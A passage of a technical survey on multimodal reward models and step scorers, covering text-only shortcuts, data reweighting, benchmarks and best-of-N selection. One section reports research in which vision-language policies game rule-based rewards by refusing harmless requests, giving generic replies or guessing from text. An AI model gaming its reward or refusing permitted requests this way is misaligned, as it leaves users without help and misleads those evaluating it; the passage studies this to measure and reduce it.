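The shortcut in POVID fairly clearly comes from its inserted false details, which often add a description that the question did not ask for. A reward model can therefore prefer the answer without the extra description, without checking whether that description is true. Because networks tend to learn simple rules, the reward model is likely to learn this one.

Answer length is also part of the problem. The better answer is the longer one in only 31.5% of POVID pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, so a reward model that learned to prefer short answers on POVID would often be wrong on RLHF-V. But the text-only models remained accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in familiar test sets, so the models must also have learned other cues.

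To measure how far an ordinary reward model depends on such cues, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs that the text-only model ranks correctly and the pairs it gets wrong. They then calculated

shortcut-failure degradation = accuracy on the first group − accuracy on the second

A reward model that correctly ranks 85% of the first group and 45% of the second would have a degradation of 40 points. Measured degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

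This measure probably overstates the dependence. Some pairs are hard for any model, and the two reward models start from the same network and train on the same pairs, so they would share some mistakes even if one of them used the image properly. One could check this by training a second ordinary reward model with a different random seed and splitting the test pairs by its successes and failures instead. If the drop were then much larger than 39.5 points, the ordinary models would share something that the text-only model lacks, presumably their use of the image.

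### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the ordinary and the text-only reward model side by side and use the second to decide how much each pair should count for the first. The weight of a pair is

weight = L_text / (L_image + L_text)

where L_image and L_text are the losses of the two models on that pair. The ordinary model then trains on its own loss multiplied by this weight. Three invented pairs show the effect. The percentages are the probabilities that each model gives to the recorded preference.

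| Pair | Ordinary model | Text-only model | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worse answer has a stray description | 60% (loss 0.51) | 95% (loss 0.05) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| The answers differ only in the colour of a car | 60% (loss 0.51) | 30% (loss 1.20) | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| The recorded preference is a mistake | 10% (loss 2.30) | 10% (loss 2.30) | 0.50 | 1.15 |

Ordinary training would count the first two pairs equally. With the weights, the pair about the car, which can't be judged from the text alone, counts nearly eight times as much as the other. The third pair shows a possible drawback. A text-only model also fails on pairs with wrong labels, so these gain influence relative to the easy pairs, and the method may work less well on carelessly labelled data.

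Developers can discard the text-only model after training, so the reweighted reward model is no slower to use. Its average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while its accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of InternVL2 gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six transfers.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded the picks. MM-Vet tests a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness, and MMHal-V tests whether answers describe things that are not in the image.

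| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Selection by an ordinary reward model gave worse results than no selection in three of the nine cases. Selection by the reweighted models gave better results than no selection in all nine, though once by only half a point. A multimodal reward model can therefore make answers worse on new questions without changing the policy, and whether it does depends on the choice of training data. These benchmarks mostly test description and recognition, and the training data consist of captions and questions about images, so the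 results do not establish whether reward models rely as heavily on text when they judge long solutions to visual problems.

### Text preferences as training data for images

Preferences between text answers are much more plentiful than preferences about images. If multimodal reward models already lean too heavily on text, training them on text alone might be expected to make this worse. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B as an explicit reward model on one data set at a time. They used two benchmarks of answer pairs about images, Multimodal RewardBench and VL-RewardBench. Some of the ranking accuracies, in per cent, were:

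| Training data | Kind | Pairs | Mathematics | Coding | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | Images | 200,000 | 79.0 | 57.2 | 78.4 |
| MMPR | Images | 2 million | 75.1 | 41.8 | 95.5 |
| Ultra-Hard | Text | 63,000 | 76.7 | 53.4 | 62.6 |
| Olmo-2 | Text | 378,000 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Tulu-3 | Text | 65,000 | 72.8 | 44.0 | 60.4 |

The mathematics and coding pairs come from Multimodal RewardBench and the hallucination pairs from VL-RewardBench. Training on text worked about as well as training on images for judging solutions to visual mathematics problems, but much worse for detecting answers that describe something absent from the image. No data set in the table worked well for coding.

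Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of text data partly to the mathematics it contains. That is plausible, because a wrong solution to a geometry problem often contains a bad step that a reader could find without the diagram. For the same reason, the mathematics score of 76.7% is a poor test of whether a reward model uses the diagram. Rerunning the benchmark without the images would show how much of the score depends on them. The hallucination score of 95.5% may also be misleading. POVID shows that the way wrong answers are produced can leave traces in the text, and a model that learned these traces would do very well on a benchmark with similar wrong answers.

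Zhang and colleagues then trained the final BaseReward model on 2.8 million pairs from three image and four text data sets. By the sizes they list, about a fifth of the pairs were text. They also replaced the single linear output layer with two layers, which had raised overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5% in an earlier test.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, relied far more on text. Their model is a generative reward model that reasons before it chooses. After supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 written judgments, it went through reinforcement learning in stages, with a rule-based reward for agreeing with the recorded preference:

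1. The model judged 400,000 pairs of text answers.
2. It judged 20,000 pairs from image and video tasks, with captions by GPT-5 in place of the pictures. Wang and colleagues then trained it to reproduce its caption-based judgments from the pictures themselves.
3. It judged 20,000 pairs with the pictures.

For comparison, they trained an explicit and a generative reward model from the same VLM, InternVL3.5-8B, on the multimodal preferences alone. The accuracies on VL-RewardBench, in per cent, were:

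| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseReward (7B) | 68.6 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| Explicit, image data only (8B) | 54.8 | 75.6 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| Generative, image data only (8B) | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| MSRL (8B) | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| MSRL without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| MSRL without the final image stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

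BaseReward has the higher mean, but it used over 2 million image pairs and started from a different VLM, so its lead over MSRL doesn't show which recipe is better. The rows from Wang and colleagues are easier to interpret. Without the final image stage, MSRL scored about 4 points higher on reasoning than the generative model trained on image preferences, but no better on hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. Text preferences seem to teach a reward model to follow an argument, but not to check the argument's premises against the image.

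The gain in reasoning is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report one combined score for the general and reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, on which MSRL scored 64.2% and the generative model trained only on image data scored 65.7%. The text stage also included the fine-tuning on written judgments, so the 7-point drop from removing that stage is not due to text preferences alone.

### Reasoning items in the benchmarks

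Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of 5,211 pairs of answers to prompts with images. For the mathematics pairs, they had one VLM answer each problem ten times, then paired a solution that reached the right final answer with one that didn't. Taking both from the same model reduces differences in style that a reward model could use as a shortcut. Experts then checked the reasoning in the solutions with right answers, and Yasunaga and colleagues discarded about 40% of the remaining problems because that reasoning was flawed. A program that checks only final answers would have accepted all of those solutions.

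Multimodal RewardBench tested general-purpose VLMs prompted to choose the better answer, because few explicit reward models for images were publicly available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for the best overall accuracy, at 72.0%. The best score was 68.9% on mathematics and 65.1% on coding, but 87.2% on short questions about images.

Scores were much higher by March 2026, when Wang and colleagues reported 91.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, again a general-purpose VLM acting as a judge. They averaged four category scores instead of counting every pair equally, and they appear to have left out the pairs about toxic content, which Yasunaga and colleagues could not release for licensing reasons. GPT-4o scored 74.9% by this method and 71.5% by the original, so the change in method accounts for only a small part of the rise. On the general and reasoning pairs together, Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.4%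 and GPT-4o 65.4%.

Explicit reward models have improved less evenly across tasks. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports one that ranked 71.0% of the mathematics pairs correctly but only 48.5% of the coding pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues' basic explicit model similarly scored 78.5% in mathematics and 49.3% in coding, while their generative model with long written reasoning scored 83.1% and 79.6%. The researchers think the generative format does better at coding because it uses knowledge the VLM already has.

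Results on VL-RewardBench, an older test with 1,250 problems, show how poorly skill on text can carry over to images. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) introduced a reward model that led the open models on this test with an overall accuracy of 65.8%. In the comparison by *Learning What Matters* (2026), this model and two others from 2025 scored between 57.6% and 60.9% on the reasoning problems. The model with the highest of those scores correctly ranked 91.8% of the reasoning pairs in the text-only RewardBench, according to *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025). The visual problems may be harder, but a 31-point gap is large enough to make text benchmarks a poor guide to performance on visual ones.

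The Skywork paper also describes two solutions that reach the same number, one concise and one that rambles and corrects itself. The model scores the concise one higher, which the paper interprets as sensitivity to the quality of reasoning. A reward model that had only learned to penalize rambling would also score it higher.

A newer benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, leaves more room for improvement. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 70% and 76% on it, and that their own judge, MJ1, reached 77.0%. These scores are averages over four tasks, and most of the benchmark concerns generated or edited images, so they are not measures of visual reasoning. Before any training as a judge, MJ1's base model, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 53.4% on 500 of the reasoning pairs. It scored 55.1% when prompted to describe the images first and then check each answer's claims against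 the description, but with 500 pairs, the 1.7-point gain could be chance.

Kumar and colleagues also ran a test that other benchmark studies could copy. They gave the base model either the right image, an image from another problem, or a blank grey square. Accuracy fell to near chance with the wrong image or the blank square. This suggests these pairs, which cover image editing as well as reasoning, can't easily be ranked from the text alone, at least by a model that hasn't been trained on similar preferences.

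### Rewards that rise while answers get worse

A reward that takes no account of the image causes more trouble when a policy trains against it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL policies with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The rewards were hand-written rules, not learned reward models:

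- The outcome-only reward checks whether the policy refused. For a risky request, refusing earns 3 points and answering costs 3. For a harmless one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing costs 1.5.
- The answer-aware reward gives less weight to refusals and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also gives points for naming objects from a list of what the image contains, and it deducts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

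All three rewards also include small adjustments for length and repetition. Yao and colleagues then had a much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judge the answers. It counted needless refusals and generic replies as reward hacking.

The outcome-only rule encourages a policy to refuse when it can't identify what the image shows. If a request is risky with probability p, refusing gets an average reward of 3p − 1.5(1 − p), and answering gets the negative of that. Refusing therefore gets the higher average reward whenever p is above one third. The training set had 234 risky and 415 harmless requests, so p was 36% for a policy that ignored both the image and the question. Such a policy would get a higher average reward by refusing everything than by answering everything, and a penalty of 0.01 points per word further favors short refusals.

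The table shows the percentage of answers that the large VLM classified as reward hacking on 320 clear-cut test requests:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Under the outcome-only reward, the 2B policy's reward rose during training, but the judge's rating of its answers fell, ending about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the rating of the SFT policy it started from. Even at 32B, 54.9% of answers were worse than the SFT policy's. Larger policies exploited the rule less often, but a better rule helped at every size.

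Adding evidence from the image increased reward hacking slightly at all four sizes. Each difference is only 7 to 11 answers, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single figure. The increase is probably because the program only looks for words, so a policy can name the knife and the table in the picture and get credit for both while misdescribing what is happening.

In a separate experiment on charts, a VLM judged whether each answer was grounded in the image, and reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate reliability, because the task changed along with the verifier. The same VLM also supplied the reward and judged the results, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy it.

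A policy can also learn to ignore the image even when the reward is exactly right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes VLMs that reach correct answers by guessing from the text, and a program that checks only the final answer rewards these guesses the same as answers read from the diagram. According to *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards improves scores on vision-language benchmarks even without visual information in training. The study therefore used scenes in which the policy has to find an unnamed target in the image to answer. Training on these scenes raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success at finding the target from 42.5% to 87.5% on test scenes more crowded than any in training. Training with grey rectangles in place of the images produced almost none of this gain. When a caption revealed the answer during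 training, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds, although the images and the reward stayed the same.

Like Li and colleagues' reweighting, this method makes a model use the image by training it on examples it can't solve otherwise. This works for both scorers and generators.

### The policy that is missing from these experiments

Studies of multimodal reward models measure how much accuracy the scorer loses under shift, but rarely compare it with a policy trained on the same data. Li and colleagues compared reward models with each other and with a baseline that used no selection, but did not fine-tune InternVL2-8B on VLFeedback, POVID or RLHF-V. Zhang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with BaseReward improved a VLM's perception, reasoning and conversation. That improvement shows that the reward model is useful, but not that it generalises better than a policy trained directly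 on the same 2.8 million pairs. Wang and colleagues' explicit and generative reward models used the same image data, but both are scorers, and neither is the implicit reward model of a DPO policy.

Li and colleagues' set-up could fill much of this gap if someone trained a DPO policy on each of the three data sets, starting from the same InternVL2-8B. Using each policy's implicit reward to rank the unfamiliar pairs, with and without images, would extend comparison (a) to VLMs. Comparing each policy's own answers to the benchmark questions with the best-of-64 selections would give comparison (b).

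Like sensitivity to wording, the text-only shortcut might well hurt the reward model's generalisation more than the policy's. A policy that learned from POVID to leave out stray descriptions would lose little, since it could still answer from the image as well as before. A reward model that learned from the same pairs to prefer answers without such descriptions would fail whenever a wrong answer was concise.

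## Selecting answers to visual problems: step scorers and self-checking

For images, most work on comparison (b) uses process reward models for best-of-N selection. This is usually more accurate than generating a single answer, even on benchmarks and with policies that weren't used to train the scorer. But a plain majority vote would give much of the gain, and it is far from clear that the scorer handles distribution shift better than a fine-tuned policy.

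### Labelling steps by finishing the solution

Labelling steps by hand is slow, so Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, adapted the automatic method that Math-Shepherd uses for text. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a VLM finish it 16 times, and counted how many endings reached the known answer. Suppose a diagram shows a right triangle with legs of 6 and 8, and the question asks for the longest side, which is 10. The labels might come out like this:

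| Step | Endings that reach 10 | Success rate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legs are 6 and 8 | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | Correct |
| The longest side is the sum of the legs | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | Correct |
| 6 + 8 = 14, so the answer is 14 | 0 of 16 | 0 | Wrong |

VisualPRM's rule counts a step as correct if at least one ending succeeds. The false claim about the sum passes because one ending happened to recover from it. Such labeling errors must be common. If a VLM recovers from a mistake one time in twenty, at least one of 16 endings will succeed 56% of the time. If the question has four options and the mistake leaves the VLM guessing at random, the figure is 99%.

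A stricter rule causes the opposite error, labeling sound steps as wrong, because the success rate also depends on how hard the problem is for the VLM. In one training example, which asks for the date in a letter, the solution's opening line merely announces that some steps will follow. Only one of the 16 completions from that line succeeded, so a stricter rule would label this harmless line wrong. When Wang, Gao and colleagues raised the threshold, the accuracy of best-of-8 selection fell slightly, from 41.1% to between 40.0% and 40.5%.

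Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a later release of the same data in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*. It had 565,000 solutions, with only 3.6% of steps labelled "wrong". They trained scorers on different quarters of the data and found that solutions mixing right and wrong steps were the most useful. Solutions with the lowest success rates contained slightly more wrong steps but were less useful, presumably because many of their "correct" labels were false. A scorer trained on a tenth of the data, chosen for mixed steps and reliable labels, was as good as one trained on the full set.

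*MM-PRM* (2025) avoids the threshold by training the scorer to predict the success rate itself. Its developers started with 10,000 school mathematics problems with images and generated about 747,000 step labels by searching for the earliest mistake in each solution. On 500 held-out problems, a random pick among 16 solutions was right 33.9% of the time. Choosing the solution with the highest average step score raised this to 43.0%. Rounding the training labels to "correct" or "wrong" removed nearly all of that gain, leaving accuracy at 34.4%. VisualPRM did well with rounded labels, perhaps because it learned from about ten times as many questions.

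### From step scores to a choice

VisualPRM takes the image, the question and the solution so far, and predicts a plus or minus sign after each step. The probability of a plus is the step's score. To choose between solutions, the system must combine each solution's step scores into one number, and the way it combines them can change the choice. If one solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 and another's all score 0.7, averaging selects the first solution (0.725 against 0.7), while comparing the lowest scores selects the second (0.7 against 0.2).

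VisualPRM scored the steps of eight solutions per problem from InternVL2.5-8B, an open VLM. Ranking solutions by their average step score and taking the top one gave 41.1% accuracy, compared with 32.8% for a single answer. Ranking them by their lowest step score gave 40.4%, and by their highest, 35.9%. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the poor result for the highest score to most solutions, including wrong ones, opening with a step that scores close to 1.

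The rule mattered far more when MM-PRM scored answers by a policy it had not trained on. Its training solutions came from MM-Policy, a version of InternVL2.5-8B that the developers had fine-tuned to write in clearly marked steps. On MM-Policy's answers, all six rules they tried beat a random pick on every benchmark. On answers by the original InternVL2.5-8B, some rules did worse than a random pick on the two hardest benchmarks (per cent correct):

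| Rule | OlympiadBench | MathVision |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Sum of the logarithms of the scores | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Lowest score | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Average score | 15.3 | 18.4 |
| Highest score | 16.7 | 20.6 |

The two failing rules both favour solutions with few steps, since an extra step can lower the result but never raise it. They probably failed because the original model sometimes wrote a bare guess in one or two steps, which these rules then selected. Ranking accuracy on single steps would not reveal this kind of response shift. The results for the average show that the step scores were still informative, but a rule that worked for one policy's format failed for another's.

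### New benchmarks and new policies

VisualPRM learned from about 400,000 solutions to questions about charts, documents, science and geometry. InternVL2.5 models of various sizes wrote all of them. Wang, Gao and colleagues then tested it on seven reasoning benchmarks, with policies from that family and two others, MiniCPM-V2.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. MMMU covers university subjects, LogicVista covers logic puzzles, and the rest cover mathematics. The table shows how many percentage points best-of-8 selection added to the accuracy of a single answer:

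| Benchmark | InternVL2.5-8B | InternVL2.5-26B | InternVL2.5-38B | InternVL2.5-78B | MiniCPM-V2.6 (new family) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (new family) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| MathVista | 4.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| MathVision | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| MathVerse | 13.0 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 16.9 | 3.2 |
| DynaMath | 8.6 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
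| WeMath | 13.0 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| LogicVista | 7.8 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Mean | 8.4 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 3.7 |

Selection helped in all 42 cases. MiniCPM gained about as much as the InternVL model of the same size, while Qwen gained less than half as much. Qwen's higher starting score (41.4% on average) doesn't fully explain this, because InternVL2.5-38B started at 44.4% and still gained 6.3 points. Either VisualPRM judges Qwen's answers less well or Qwen's eight answers differ less from one another. Knowing how often at least one of the eight was right would help decide between the two.

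Some of the single-answer scores come from a public leaderboard, which may have used different prompts. This hardly matters for InternVL2.5-8B, since a random pick among its sampled solutions averaged 33.0%, against 32.8% for the single answer. But MiniCPM's gains on MathVerse and WeMath may be inflated.

MM-PRM's developers tested new benchmarks more directly, because they also had held-out problems of the kind used in training (MM-K12). The table shows the gain from best-of-16 selection over a random pick:

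| Policy | MM-K12 (familiar) | OlympiadBench | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Policy | 8.9 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 10.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 10.0 | 10.2 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 12.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 6.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

The gain was smaller on the new benchmarks in all but one of the 20 cases. Averaged over the four new benchmarks, it ranged from 29% of the gain on familiar problems (for the 38B policy) to 76% (for InternVL2.5-8B). The scorer was therefore still useful, but probably less so. We can't tell how much less from the raw gains, because they also depend on how often a policy's 16 answers include both right and wrong ones.

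By contrast, switching from MM-Policy to the original InternVL2.5-8B did no visible harm once a suitable rule combined the scores. The original model gained more than MM-Policy on every benchmark. But all five policies are closely related, so this is a milder test of response shift than VisualPRM's trials with MiniCPM and Qwen.

### Selection against a majority vote

Wang, Gao and colleagues compared VisualPRM with a majority vote and with an outcome reward model trained on nearly the same data, with one label per solution. Mean accuracies over the seven benchmarks, in per cent, were:

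| Selection method | InternVL2.5-8B, 8 answers | InternVL2.5-8B, 128 answers | MiniCPM-V2.6, 8 answers | MiniCPM-V2.6, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 38.8 | 40.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| Outcome reward model | 39.7 | 39.7 | 35.8 | 38.2 |
| VisualPRM | 41.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 40.4 |

With InternVL2.5-8B, using VisualPRM to choose among eight answers gains 8.4 points over a single answer. A vote among eight answers gains 6.0 points without the scorer, so most of the improvement comes from having eight attempts. With MiniCPM, VisualPRM gains 8.0 points and the vote gains 3.7.

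With eight answers to choose from, VisualPRM beat the vote by 4.3 points for MiniCPM, whose answers were not in its training data, and by 2.4 points for InternVL2.5-8B. This is the study's best evidence that a step scorer can transfer to another policy's answers, because the vote and the scorer choose from the same samples. Part of the difference may be that voting helps a weaker policy less.

With InternVL2.5-8B, accuracy with the outcome reward model fell from 40.4% for 64 answers to 39.7% for 128, which may be a mild case of over-optimisation. VisualPRM, the process reward model, showed no such decline in mean accuracy. On LogicVista with MiniCPM, however, the outcome model beat VisualPRM by 1.5 points with eight answers and 2.4 with 128.

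DynaMath is also an exception, perhaps for a different reason. With InternVL2.5-8B, the majority vote beat VisualPRM at every sample size, by 3.2 points with 128 answers. The benchmark presents several variants of each question, and the accuracy reported here counts a question as solved only if the model solves every variant. A vote depends only on the policy's most frequent answer, so it may give steadier results when the numbers or shapes in a question change. This is at most a possibility, because MiniCPM usually did better with VisualPRM on the same benchmark.

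MM-PRM compares selection only with a random pick, so its gains include any improvement that a vote alone would have produced. Neither project reports a vote weighted by the reward model's scores, the strongest method in Sun and colleagues' text experiments.

### A step scorer against a fine-tuned policy

The results for *MM-PRM* also allow a rough version of comparison (b) itself. MM-Policy is InternVL2.5-8B after SFT on several million mathematics problems, and the scorer can select among answers from either model. Accuracies in per cent were:

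| | MM-K12 | OlympiadBench | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, random pick | 27.0 | 5.2 | 56.4 | 36.3 | 10.0 |
| Original model, best of 16 | 37.8 | 15.3 | 63.5 | 42.6 | 19.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy, random pick | 33.9 | 15.4 | 62.9 | 43.0 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuned policy, best of 16 | 42.8 | 24.0 | 67.6 | 46.3 | 27.1 |

On MM-K12, selecting among the original model's answers beat taking one answer from the fine-tuned policy by 3.9 points. On the other four benchmarks, the two approaches were about level, with means of 35.2% and 35.8%. The lead from selection therefore disappeared on new problems, whereas it should have grown if scorers generalised better than policies.

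The comparison is unfair to both the scorer and the policy. The scorer started from the fine-tuned policy, so it had been trained on all of that policy's data as well as the step labels, and it had 16 answers to choose from. But MM-K12 was much closer to the scorer's step labels than to most of the policy's training data, which came from more than a dozen other collections. Some of those collections may resemble the four "new" benchmarks. A fair comparison could fine-tune MM-Policy further on the correct solutions behind the step labels and take a majority vote over 16 of its answers.

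Using the fine-tuned policy and the scorer together gave the best result on every benchmark, so a developer who has the resources can benefit from using the data to train both.

### Sound steps from a misread picture

VisualPRM also improves answers to problems without images. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, from 75.5% to 81.6% on 500 problems from MATH. It has evidently learned something general about checking written mathematics, but such checking can fail on problems with images in a way it can't on problems with only text.

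Suppose a drawing shows a cylinder with a radius of 3 cm and a height of 8 cm, and the policy swaps the two numbers. It may then state the correct formula for the volume, substitute the swapped numbers and multiply correctly. Each of these steps follows from the one before, so a scorer that checks only the reasoning will approve them all. A scorer that looks at the drawing may misread it in the same way.

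In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show an example of VisualPRM rewarding a fluent step about a cylindrical hole that does not exist. They also studied the wrong steps in VisualProcessBench, a set of 2,866 solutions whose steps people had labelled for the VisualPRM project. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort these steps by cause, had people review some of its decisions, and found that the main cause was misreading the image.

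Their remedy checks the visual premises separately from the reasoning:

1. The policy writes its solution and states, for each step, which fact from the image the step relies on, if any.
2. Another model, trained to extract facts from images, lists the lengths, angles, relations and parts that it finds. It does this once per problem.
3. A program compares the policy's claims with this list and gives each claim a support value between 0 and 1. The geometric mean of these values is the reliability r.
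4. A step verifier scores each step from −1 to 1. The system then multiplies the scores of steps that rely on the image by σ(10(r − 0.5)).

If three claims have support values of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88, r is 0.92 and the multiplier is 0.98, so a step score of 0.8 barely changes. If the third claim has no support because one number was misread, r falls to about 0.01 and the multiplier to 0.007, which reduces the score of every step that relies on the image to almost zero.

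On VisualProcessBench, the new verifier scored 67.5 and VisualPRM scored 62.0, while guessing scores 50. The score is the average of F1 for correct steps and F1 for wrong steps. F1 combines how many steps of that kind a model finds with how often it is right when it labels a step that way. Without the list of facts, the new verifier scored 62.1, about the same as VisualPRM, so the list accounts for the improvement.

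The reliability multiplier is probably not the source of the gain. In this test, a step counts as correct if its score is above zero, and multiplying a score by a positive number can't change its sign. A more likely source is the list of facts, which the verifier also reads directly. Wang, Guan and colleagues report that results vary slightly, between 66.7 and 67.5, when they change the multiplier's threshold, but their formula doesn't explain this variation.

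The multiplier can affect best-of-N, where the size of the scores matters. The table shows how far the new method's best-of-8 accuracy was above or below VisualPRM's, in percentage points:

| Policy | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse | WeMath | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | +7.8 | −3.6 | −6.3 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +7.6 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | +6.5 | −1.5 | −6.6 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +5.4 |
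| InternVL2.5-38B | +9.6 | +2.4 | +1.0 | +3.8 | +5.0 | +3.3 |

Over the six benchmarks, the new method leads by 1.3, 1.0 and 4.2 points on average. Its worst results are on MathVerse, which is surprising because the version used here puts the whole question inside the image, and a method designed to catch misreadings should do well there. The VisualPRM figures are identical to those in the original VisualPRM study, so the two scorers apparently chose from different sets of answers. The new method's prompt asks the policy to name its visual premises, and that alone may have changed the quality of the answers.

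Separate checking also moves the problem of distribution shift to the model that extracts the facts, which was trained on geometry problems and tables. If it misses a fact in an unfamiliar kind of image, a correct claim about that fact gets a support value of zero, just like an invented one. An incomplete list can be worse than no list. When Wang, Guan and colleagues deleted facts from the list in one severe test, the verifier's score fell to 35.8, compared with 62.1 without a list.

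### VLMs as judges of their own answers

If VLMs recognise correct answers more easily than they produce them, a VLM could select among its own answers without a trained reward model. When Wang, Gao and colleagues prompted InternVL2.5-8B to do this, it reached 33.2%, against 33.0% for a random pick. InternVL2.5-78B reached only 34.2% when judging the smaller model's answers. Both models gave most solutions similar scores. On VisualProcessBench, the 8B model's F1 score was 76.8 for correct steps and 19.2 for wrong ones, because it labelled nearly every step correct.

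VisualPRM also has 8 billion parameters, and it reached 41.1% on the same task. Training can therefore make a VLM of this size much better at judging solutions than prompting alone can.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, tested VLMs that had been through reinforcement learning, which some researchers believe teaches models to check their own work. Each model saw all of its answers to a problem together and chose one. The tests were 754 geometry problems from GeoQA and 1,000 varied problems from MathVista. With eight answers per problem, the accuracies in per cent were:

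| Model | GeoQA, single answer | GeoQA, own choice | GeoQA, majority vote | MathVista, own choice | MathVista, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 31.2 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 56.4 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 61.1 | 66.0 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 23.5 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 52.3 | 57.7 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 58.9 | 62.1 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

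The majority vote won 19 of the 20 comparisons, counting the tests with four answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models are worse at verifying than at generating, the reverse of what studies of text models have often found.

Losing to a majority vote is weak evidence for that conclusion. If five of a model's eight answers agree on the right result, the vote is always right, so a judge that chose correctly 85% of the time would lose to it despite clearly beating the 62.5% accuracy of a random pick. On GeoQA, for three of the five models, the model's own choice was right more often than a single answer. The VLAA-Thinker models also tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing, so their low scores partly reflect a failure to follow the instruction.

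Wu and colleagues also report that the models often judged better without the image. In their tables, removing it improved the choice in ten comparisons, worsened it in nine and made no difference in one. The image therefore gave no consistent benefit, which is still a poor result for models meant to check answers about it.

Work on image captions found the opposite. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and identified the hallucinated objects. They then asked the same model whether each of these objects was in the image, and deleted the object from the caption if the model answered no. The sentence-level hallucination rate fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

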